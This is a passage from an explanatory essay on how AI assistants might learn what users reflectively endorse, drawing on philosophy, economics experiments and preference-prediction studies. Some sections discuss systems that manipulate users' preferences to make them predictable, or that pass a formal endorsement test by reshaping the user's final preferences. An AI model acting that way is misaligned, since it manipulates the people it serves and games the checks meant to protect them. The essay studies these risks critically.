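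Railton had anticipated part of the problem. We can often say how someone's desires would change if they learned one thing, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. Full information might then be the sum of many such lessons if their order makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big "if." He also accepts that several options may tie for best.

His reply works better for small decisions than for large ones. To advise Ruth on the length of an answer, an assistant needs only a few facts about accuracy and her reading habits. To help her decide whether to emigrate, it has to compare whole lives, so it faces Sobel's problem.

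A further objection is that the choice of ideal conditions can decide the outcome. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) includes self-control among the conditions for a considered preference, whereas Railton asks for information, imagination and sound reasoning. Suppose a user knows exactly what she gives up by spending her evenings watching videos and still enjoys them. Railton's adviser might approve. Adding self-control as a condition makes disapproval more likely, but it assumes that she ought to control her urge to watch.

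*Against utilitarianism*, a blog post about Sobel's paper, quotes a deeper worry about idealizing. A thermometer has to work properly because there is a temperature for it to measure. But most philosophers who appeal to an ideal self say that her approval makes something good, not that she detects goodness that was already there, so it is unclear why she has to be well informed. Railton can answer this because he holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him and explain what Lonnie-Plus would want.

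### Adaptive preferences

People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that this makes preferences a poor guide to how well deprived people are doing, since someone with few opportunities may sincerely report that she is content. More information may not change her mind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced.

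Suppose an assistant keeps misunderstanding a user's dialect. She gives up and writes in standard English, and after a year she prefers it. Her behavior, her stated preference and her considered judgment might now all agree. Railton could reply that her adviser knows how she acquired this preference and what others she could still develop. But the adviser's verdict still depends on what she cares about, which may also have changed during that year.

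Goodin proposes giving less weight to a person's own judgment in such cases. But an adapted preference can look the same as a deliberate decision to want less, such as a monk's. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the person's history and the options she had, which surveys and click logs usually don't contain.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that even well-informed preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They argue that preferences come from more basic values. People first evaluate their options by particular values, such as honesty or comfort, then weigh those values against each other where they can, and finally decide. A record of the decision leaves out the reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

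Sometimes weighing the options doesn't settle which is better. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If an assistant scores each option and recommends the higher one, it relies on a preference the person doesn't have.

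They want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't assume that her tastes in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values, even where they conflict with an immediate request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

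The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it treats those preferences as evidence of how to help rather than as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already works this way. The people who compare answers for AI companies usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves.

This doesn't remove the need for reflective endorsement. A good assistant that puts Ruth's values ahead of her request must still find out which values are hers, and following the rule against manipulation requires a view of which changes are acceptable. Negotiated standards could also leave her with an assistant that most people approve of but she doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against verbosity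 in math homework. Ruth's dispute with herself about length is probably similar enough for preference learning to apply.

### When the system changes the user

So far, Ruth's tastes have stayed the same while someone tried to identify them. Suppose instead that her assistant follows her ratings and gives her long answers for a year, and she comes to like them. When she wrote the setting, Ruth would have objected to a year like this, but after living through it she approves.

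Companies can have a reason to cause such changes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) explains that a system that has to predict what its users will do can succeed by making them more predictable. Ashton and Franklin don't think every change is bad, because users welcome some of them. They propose separating welcome changes from unwelcome ones by learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. For example, a person with a guilty pleasure likes something she wishes she didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired by study but resent the same taste if a company instilled it.

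Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing someone material likely to change her. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right. They admit that a system might get around both safeguards by changing her meta-preferences first. Frankfurt's account has the same problem. His willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and a system that produced both the addiction and the delight would pass Frankfurt's test.

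Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, state a formal condition for reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative course. An acceptable system keeps D below a tolerance, ε. Because D depends on her final preferences, a system can pass by changing them. If D runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.2, a year of long answers that Ruth would have scored 0.7 at the start passes if it has changed her enough that she scores it 0.1 at the end.

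Kanwal and Tran add other conditions to prevent this. One limits the sum, over all time steps, of the gaps between the person's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline. Suppose Ruth's taste for length, on a 10-point scale, rises half a point a month above the baseline. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and they add up to 39 over the year. If the limit is 20, the system exceeds it in the ninth month. A shift of 2 points in the first month that persists adds 2 every month and reaches 24 over the year, so good teaching could exceed the limit as easily as manipulation. Much depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide where people start out addicted or suffer discrimination.

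Training methods already favor a person's preferences at some moments over others. Kanwal and Tran, drawing on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain that imitating people's behavior favors their early preferences, training on their ratings favors judgments they make after an interaction, and feeds favor whatever engages them at the moment. A designer might try to avoid favoring any moment by accepting only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could have. Often, little besides inaction would pass that test.

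We have reason to trust the earlier Ruth because she judged before the system could influence her, but she did not know what a year of long answers would be like. The later Ruth knows, but the system helped form her standards. Giving the earlier self a veto would rule out much of education, while relying only on the later self would excuse successful manipulation. A change is probably easiest to defend when the earlier self agreed to the kind of influence involved and the later self, still free to leave, is glad of the result. If the two disagree, we need a further moral judgment, which none of these proposals supplies, about which changes are legitimate.

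### Five ways to measure reflection

Researchers can't consult Ruth-Plus, so they use substitutes. Railton warned that giving someone the information she needs, or even just asking her to reflect, may change the interests a researcher hopes to observe. Each of the common methods has this problem to some degree.

The simplest method is to ask people about their ideal preferences, as some of the feed experiments do when they ask what people would like their feed to show them. This invites people to think beyond the moment, but they can state an ideal without having to act on it. A user may describe the person she would like to be, or the one she would like the researcher to see. Answers also depend on wording. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two rates give the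 same information.

Researchers can also ask afterward whether something was worthwhile, when the person knows what it was like. But people often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Goodin describes a similar effect in weak-willed people, who stop regarding something as in their interest once they have failed to act on it. And a user who spent the evening on her phone can't compare that evening with the one she would otherwise have had.

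A researcher could show Ruth where her setting conflicts with her ratings and ask which she wants to keep, much as some economic experiments invite people to reconsider conflicting choices. But she might change one just to look consistent. The researcher also has to decide what counts as an inconsistency. Ruth may want short answers on weekdays and long ones on Sundays, which would not be a conflict.

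Another method is to offer people limits on their own future behavior, such as a daily cap on an app. Accepting a limit has consequences, so it is better evidence than complaining about screen time. But declining one proves little, since a person may value flexibility or overestimate her willpower. The method also gives what people want when they plan ahead priority over what they want in the moment, and as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, whether it deserves that priority is the question in dispute.

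Asking again after a delay filters out moods and passing impulses. But people may remember and repeat their first answer, and if the answer changes, the researcher can't easily tell whether the person reflected or was influenced by something that happened in between, including the system itself. A stable answer can also rest on a false belief that waiting alone would not correct. Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about how to learn rested partly on false beliefs about learning, and that correcting those beliefs changed the preferences.

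### How the yardstick can pick the winner

Most of these methods produce statements, and this matters when a study compares stated values with behavior. A statement reflects what the person would endorse, but also habits of self-description, such as wanting to sound sensible. A choice reflects what she would endorse too, along with momentary pulls, such as the impressive look of a long answer. In the simplest case:

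statement = r + m

choice = r + h

Here r is the person's reflective view, m is whatever is peculiar to her statements, and h is whatever is peculiar to her choices. Suppose that the three are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, that m and h stay the same over time, and that there is no random noise. The correlations are then:

| Signal | With her reflective view | With a later statement | With a later choice |
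|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier statement | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Past choice | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, stated values and behavior are equally good guides to what people would endorse. Yet scoring them against a later statement would strongly favor stated values, and scoring them against a later choice would do the opposite. Adding the same amount of random noise to every measure lowers the scores but doesn't change which signal scores higher. Real measures have messier quirks, and a careful reflective interview may share fewer of them with a line on a settings page than the example assumes. The bias would then be smaller, but probably in the same direction.

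This is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire, which served as both the signal and the standard, could not show whether stated values serve people better than their choices do. Ellis and Huang's held-out lottery choices have the opposite bias, favoring past choices because they share the same format. A standard based on group averages would favor demographics. Future choices also leave out some things people endorse. Lazar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants public debate to support democracy but never sees a button that would express it.

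A yardstick biased against a signal can still provide good evidence when that signal does well. If Ruth's past ratings predicted her considered statement better than her earlier statement did, a shared format could not explain the result. The PRISM finding that written requests for shorter answers helped predict ratings is modest evidence of this kind, because the requests were statements and the yardstick was a set of choices. Researchers could also use a yardstick that is less like either signal. For example, they could tell Ruth how accurate the long and short answers were, wait a week, and have her choose which kind to get for the next month.

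## Economic experiments: stated, paid and reconsidered choices

We would probably learn more about Ruth from a choice she has to live with for a month than from a line she typed on a settings page. Economists have tested a version of this for decades, mostly by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers show people a conflict among their own choices and ask which choice they want to keep. These experiments come closer to measuring reflective endorsement.

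### Asking for a price

A cleaner lake has no market price, so economists often estimate its value by asking people. In contingent valuation, a survey describes the lake and a plan to clean it, then asks respondents how much they would pay, or whether they would vote for the plan if it raised their taxes by a certain amount. The tax increase varies between respondents. If 70 percent would accept $10, half would accept $30 and 20 percent would accept $80, the median value is $30.

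In a discrete choice survey, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price. One assistant might cost $10 a month and remember past conversations, while another costs $4 and forgets them. The researcher uses a model such as the logit rule to estimate how much each feature adds to utility. If memory adds 0.9 and each extra dollar subtracts 0.15, memory is worth 0.9 / 0.15 = $6 a month.

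People can answer both kinds of survey without paying anything. In 1964, the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a method that uses real money. The buyer names the most she would pay, then someone draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her bid, she buys at that price, not at her bid. If it is higher, she buys nothing.

Suppose a mug is worth $6 to Ruth, and the price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. Her gain is $6 minus the price whenever she buys:

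| Price drawn | Bid of $4 | Bid of $6 | Bid of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $4 | Gains $5, $4, $3 or $2 | Same | Same |
| $5 | No purchase | Gains $1 | Gains $1 |
| $6 | No purchase | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| $7 | No purchase | No purchase | Loses $1 |
| $8 | No purchase | No purchase | Loses $2 |
| $9 or $10 | No purchase | No purchase | No purchase |
| Average gain | $1.40 | $1.50 | $1.20 |

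Ruth does best by bidding exactly $6, which is what the mug is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she buys it but not the price she pays. If she bids $8 instead, the outcome changes only when the price is $7 or $8, and she then pays more than the mug is worth to her. If she bids $4, she misses the chance to buy it for $5.

Paying people for accurate answers doesn't guarantee that they will give them. Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card worth $2 and used the selling version of the method to ask for the lowest price they would take for it. The right answer was $2, but only about one in six came within five cents of it on the first try. Many seem to have thought they would receive whatever price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

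Even an accurate bid measures only how much someone wants a thing at that moment, not whether she would endorse buying it.

### How far statements exceed payments

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for people's tendency to say they would pay more than they actually do. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues reached a lower figure in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), which covered 28 studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and real questions. The median ratio of stated to actual values was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay $13.50 and paid $10. The mean was about 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps. Penn and Hu collected about 900 comparisons from more than 100 studies for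 *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018) and also found a median close to 1.4.

A typical overstatement is therefore around a third, but it varies a lot. List and Gallet found larger gaps for public goods, such as a nature reserve, than for things people buy for themselves. They also found larger gaps when researchers asked what people would accept for giving something up than when researchers asked what people would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues found smaller gaps when respondents chose between options than when they named an amount. Their study found only weak evidence that public goods make the gap bigger, and they warned that their results depended heavily on how they set up the analysis.

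Researchers have tried to shrink the gap by telling respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay. They have also asked people who say yes how certain they are, and counted only the confident ones. Penn and Hu found that both methods tend to reduce the gap. But the certainty method needs a cutoff, and researchers have often picked the one that makes the survey match actual payments. A cutoff chosen this way corrects the answers toward what people actually pay, whether or not respondents would endorse those payments.

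All of these studies treat the payment as the true value. This makes sense for a company forecasting sales, but they can't show which answer a person endorses. Suppose Ruth says she would give $30 to her local library, and gives $10 when a volunteer comes to the door. She may have exaggerated to seem generous, in which case the $10 is the better guide. Or she may sincerely think she ought to give $30, but be reluctant to part with the money. A study of hypothetical bias would record the same ratio of 3 in both cases.

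Hypothetical bias matters less when a system only has to pick the best option. If people are asked what they would pay for each of four assistants and all four prices are a third too high, the ranking is still right. The bias would do more harm if people exaggerated the value of some features more than others, for example by overstating how much they would pay for accuracy because it sounds sensible.

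### When answers have consequences

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007) that what matters is whether respondents think their answers might influence something they care about, and that the contrast between hypothetical and real questions is too simple. If respondents expect no such influence, economic theory doesn't predict what they will say, because they have no incentive to choose one answer over another.

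Suppose a survey asks Ruth whether she would vote for a park that would add $40 to her taxes, and the park is worth $30 to her. If there is a probability p that her answer decides the matter, saying yes changes her expected welfare by

p × (30 − 40)

If p is one in a thousand, saying yes costs her one cent on average. Even a cost that small gives her a reason to say no, and so does any p above zero. If p is zero, she no longer has that reason and may as well say yes to please the interviewer.

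Landry and List (2007) tested this with visitors to a sports memorabilia show. Some voted in a purely hypothetical referendum, some in one that might count, and some in one that definitely would. The hypothetical votes differed from those that definitely counted, but the votes that might count were statistically indistinguishable from those that definitely did.

Consequences can also give people a reason to mislead. Carson and Groves point out that someone asked about a voluntary donation may say yes to get the fundraising started, then leave the giving to others. Someone asked about a new product may say yes so that a company will make it, since she can decide later whether to buy it. In the park example, Ruth does best by answering truthfully because she faces a single yes-or-no question and would have to pay the tax if the plan passed.

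By this standard, Ruth's line about short answers is better evidence than a reply to a research questionnaire, because her assistant will act on it. But if the assistant keeps writing too much, she might exaggerate and ask for two sentences when she wants five.

### The dispute over contingent valuation

The argument over contingent valuation became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. On behalf of the state of Alaska, Carson and colleagues asked American households whether they would pay a one-time tax for a program to prevent another such spill. The median household would pay about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationwide. Most of these people would never visit the area, so their purchases and trips could not have revealed how much they valued it.

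Exxon funded research by critics of the method. In one study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. Separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that such answers express approval of a good cause rather than a preference for one amount over another. In their view, people make up a value for the birds when asked rather than reporting one they already have.

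Carson replied that the bird survey was a bad test because it also told respondents that even the largest number was only about 2 percent of the population. He argued that most surveys that test whether people offer more money for a larger amount of a good find that they do. He and three colleagues also compared survey values with values inferred from behavior, such as what people spend to reach a park. Across 616 comparisons in 83 studies, the survey values were about 11 percent lower on average. This is evidence against the idea that surveys always inflate values, although the comparisons cover goods people already use and not distant wildlife.

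A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended asking people to vote on a specific tax and reminding them what else they could do with the money. Hausman was not persuaded, and argued in 2012 that the amounts people offer should add up, not just rise with the size of the good. If Ruth would pay $20 to protect one lake and, having paid that, another $15 to protect a second, she should be willing to pay $35 for both together. He thought surveys usually fail this test.

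Each side is probably right about different questions. People can say fairly well what they would give up for something familiar, such as a day at a park, but may not have settled how much they value something they have never thought about. A similar difference may explain why plain requests about length were more informative than ratings of broad qualities in PRISM. Asking for short answers means accepting less detail, whereas someone can rate every good quality as important without giving anything up.

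### Choosing what would make us happier

Choices can be judged by happiness as well as money. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones gave about 2,700 people pairs of imaginary situations. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

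People's choices matched their expectations of what would make them happier in roughly four out of five cases. When the two differed, it was often in the same direction. In the sleep example, more people chose the higher salary than expected to be happier with it. Their expectations about other things, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and a happy family, helped explain the choices that expected happiness didn't.

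A choice that makes someone less happy is therefore not always a mistake. A mother who takes a tiring job to pay for her children's education may fully endorse her choice, while someone who takes it for status might not, and the survey doesn't distinguish the two. Its choices were also hypothetical, so it compares two kinds of statement and doesn't show what people do when they are actually offered the job.

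### Preferences over whole lives

It's hard to tell from behavior how much people value health and a long life. Economists often try to infer what people would pay for safety from the higher wages in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, explain why this isn't automatically better than asking. People who take dangerous jobs aren't typical, the jobs differ in other ways, and workers are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. Some people also believe that life is priceless but fail to wear a seatbelt, so their behavior understates how much they value it.

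Their own method asks people which of two completed lives they would prefer for themselves, so nobody has to think about probabilities. Each life is described in a story a few paragraphs long. A research assistant wrote 28 basic stories with details about work, family, friends and hobbies. The researchers randomly varied each character's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population.

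People's choices responded clearly to income, length of life and hardship at work, but the estimates for good health and year of birth were too imprecise to be useful. Abdel Haq and colleagues divide each effect by the effect of income to turn it into a value. This also removes some noise, because if a fifth of people choose at random, every effect shrinks by a fifth and their ratios stay the same. A value of 0.5 for a whole story means that its mix of family, work and community, compared with the average story's, is worth as much as about 65 percent more income.

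When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random in 30 percent of cases. On that estimate, even a perfect model of someone's preferences would predict only about 85 percent of her choices, because she would pick the life she liked less in half of the random cases. Researchers who score signals against a single held-out choice should therefore not expect accuracy close to 100 percent.

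Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before the human results were published. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, while the model agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time, or 68 percent if it reasoned first. The model did better than another person partly because its choices were less noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for noise, it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. A person's own earlier choice was still the best predictor, matching the later one 74 percent of the time.

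GPT-5.4 predicted individual choices better when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, but its values for a longer life and for hardship at work were further from the human ones. They differed by between 50 and 150 percent when it reasoned first, and were within 50 percent when it answered directly.

In a further test, the researchers gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to topics like risk, work and money. Neither addition improved its results much. This is weak evidence against those signals. The model may not have learned how they relate to preferences about lives, because many of its training texts contain little information about who wrote them.

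All these comparisons use people's choices on paper as the standard. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be reproducing people's biases along with their preferences. They suggest testing this in cases where researchers already know which answers are mistakes.

### The choice that Savage took back

One way to look for mistakes is to show people their conflicting choices. The best-known example uses a problem by the French economist Maurice Allais, which is easiest to see with 100 numbered lottery tickets:

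| | Ticket 11 | Tickets 1 to 10 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Option B | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Option C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Option D | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, but they also prefer D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The independence axiom, a principle of standard decision theory, implies that someone who picks A should also pick C.

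The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built his theory on a similar principle, also picked A and D when Allais showed him the problem. After thinking about it, he switched from D to C and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought there was no error, since certainty can be worth something in itself.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would follow Savage. They asked 29 people to choose, showed them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have. In a second experiment, described in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, but most of them then followed the axiom in the Allais problem.

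The sample was small and nobody was paid. But later experiments with real payments also found that people often stand by choices that break the axiom, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

### Changing the choice or the principle

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also asked people to commit to general principles. They explained six principles to 110 people, mostly students, and asked whether they wanted each one applied to their choices automatically or would rather choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned. About 85 percent wanted each principle applied. Only about 10 percent wanted reversed versions, such as one that would give them C over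 A.

Participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had adopted a principle broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. There was thus no evidence that wanting to follow a principle made people more likely to follow it.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every conflict between her choices and a principle she had adopted. She could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither.

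| Principle | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer the lottery with better chances of a larger prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
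| Reversed versions | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that didn't remove the conflict. The percentages refer to conflicts, not people, and one person could have up to 22.

When people resolved a conflict between a principle and their choices, they changed the choices more than three times as often as they dropped the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They think fatigue explains some of the conflicts people left unresolved. In a version where declining a principle cost $1, participants left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved but 65 percent of their last ones.

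A follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only independence and its reversed version, is less encouraging. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, whichever of the two rules was involved. Some people apparently defer to any rule they have already accepted, even a bad one. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people changed their choices only because they had thought harder and found a mistake, we would expect the higher scorers to show the stronger preference for changing them.

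### Comparing choices without naming the principle

Benjamin and colleagues avoided this problem by not asking anyone to adopt a principle. They gave 596 Cornell University students imaginary choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same investment in several ways. For example, one screen showed a 50 percent chance followed by another 50 percent chance, and another showed a single 25 percent chance. They later put pairs of conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came.

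Those 237 students revised their choices toward consistency in 46 percent of conflicts. The researchers also asked about pairs that already agreed, and students changed those only 1.9 percent of the time, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. The share of students with no conflicts of this kind rose from 4 percent at the start to 34 percent by the end of the second session, and the median number of conflicts fell from six to one.

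Students couldn't drop a principle in this experiment because they never adopted one. The closest they could come was to say that the two choices should differ. When they explained why, 57 percent of their answers were that the situations were different enough, and 25 percent were that some options were equally good. Students broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2 percent of possible cases) as at the start (13.9 percent). That principle implies that an investor's choice at 50 shouldn't depend on whether she turned down a safe investment at 35. If students had only wanted to look consistent, they would probably have made these choices consistent too.

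The students probably still felt some pressure to be consistent. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling them that they had chosen one thing in one question "but" another elsewhere, because "but" suggests an error. When students revised a choice, 46 percent of the reasons they gave were that they had made a mistake, and 38 percent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle, but the second could equally mean that the experiment created a preference rather than uncovering one.

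If reflection uncovers something stable, students should reach similar answers on both visits. Their initial choices matched across visits 68.1 percent of the time, and their reconsidered choices 72.2 percent. This is some evidence of a stable preference, but a four-point increase is small after so much reconsideration.

### Why some people stand by their choices

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make it easier to see why someone might reject a principle. They left out the reversed rules, which may have made the others look good by comparison, and most participants saw the lotteries in a format that showed what each would pay on the same draw. One pair worked like this:

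| Numbers drawn | Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 18 | Nothing | €9 |
| 19 to 38 | €30 | €9 |
| 39 to 80 | €9 | Nothing |
| 81 to 100 | Nothing | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first is better by the usual standard. But anyone who picks the first and then sees the number 90 will know that the second would have paid €30, and some people may choose the second to avoid that regret.

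On average, 61 percent of the 237 participants wanted their choices made for them according to each of the four principles, well below the 85 percent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. Everyone could then revise their decisions, including people who had never adopted the principle. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the principle, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still violating it. About 70 percent of the violations that met either definition were intentional.

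That figure depends partly on the definition. Someone who didn't understand a principle, rejected it and then kept her choices the same would count as breaking it on purpose, which understates mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach overstates them, since it examines only people who had already accepted the principle. The true share of mistakes may well lie between the two estimates.

Whether people see a violation as a mistake also seems to depend on the principle. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six principles: transitivity, and the principle that removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your choice. They suggest that the other four may be so complex that people don't recognize a violation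 even when someone points it out.

Ruth's conflict is simpler, since she can easily see that she asks for short answers and rewards long ones. But she isn't logically required to resolve it, so an assistant that points it out should let her keep both the request and the habit.

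## Prediction studies: what group membership says about an individual

Each experiment so far began with something a person had said or chosen. When Ruth first opens an assistant, it has neither, and may know only that she is 68. How useful her age is depends on how much people of different ages differ, compared with people of the same age.

### How much a group can explain

Statisticians measure how much people differ by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It always splits into two parts:

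total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Suppose people's preference for formal answers, measured on a 100-point scale, has a variance of 100, so a typical person is about 10 points from the average. If differences between age groups account for 10 units of that variance, the other 90 come from differences among people in the same age group. A system that knows only a person's age group can do no better than guess the group's average. That reduces the average squared error from 100 to 90, and the typical miss from 10 points to about 9.5. A more capable model can't improve on this with the same information.

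With the same figures and two age groups of equal size, the averages would be about 6 points apart. If tastes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older person would like formality more than a randomly chosen younger one about 68 percent of the time, so a generalization that is true of the groups would be wrong for nearly a third of such pairs.

Group membership explains less than 10 percent of the variation in many attitudes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that in a large American survey, people's political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5 percent of the variation in their confidence in banks. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. Within a country, predictions from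 five demographic facts typically had a correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation.

### Combining the group with the person

Once Ruth has rated some answers, the assistant can combine her record with the average for her age:

estimate = w × her average + (1 − w) × her group's average

w = nt / (nt + s)

Here n is the number of ratings, t is the variance within her group, and s is the variance of the noise in a single rating. When people her age differ more from one another, their average predicts her ratings less well, so a larger t puts more weight on her own record. A larger s means noisier ratings and puts more weight on the group.

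Suppose t is 90, as in the example, and s is 300. If people of Ruth's age average 60 for formality and her first five ratings average 40, w is 0.60 and the estimate is 48. After twenty ratings with the same average, w is 0.86 and the estimate is 43. The table compares this method with one that ignores her age and starts from the average for all users:

| Ratings so far | Weight on her record | Expected squared error, age ignored | Expected squared error, age used |
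|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 75 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 37.5 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Knowing Ruth's age reduces the error by 10 units on the first day, 1.5 after five ratings and less than 0.2 after twenty. This is the best statistical case for using demographics only while a user is new.

The formula assumes that Ruth's taste is stable, that every rating measures the same taste, and that the errors in her ratings are unrelated. If she always rates long answers too highly because they impress her at a glance, more ratings will make the assistant more confident without correcting the error. Twenty ratings of formality may also be little help in predicting how she wants to hear bad news, so the assistant may know little about even a long-time user's preferences on a new topic.

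In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of "digital twins," which are models that imitate particular people. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict the same person's answers in 19 new studies. Its average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 when it had only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.629 for random answers. Hundreds of answers apparently improved the predictions little when few of them concerned the question being predicted.

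But a model can score well on this kind of accuracy by guessing near the middle of the scale. Peng and colleagues therefore also measured, for each question, the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.197 when the model had the full record and 0.145 when it had only demographics. The personal answers helped the model tell people apart, though not very well.

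### When demographics work as a name tag

Demographics should help most with new users. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a model to predict how individuals would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and intimacy. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people and judged each prediction against the person's actual rating.

In one test, the model had already seen other ratings by the same people. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but adding an identification number, which let the model link each person's ratings, improved them much more. Once the model had the number, demographics made no substantial difference, much as the weighting formula predicts for users with a long record.

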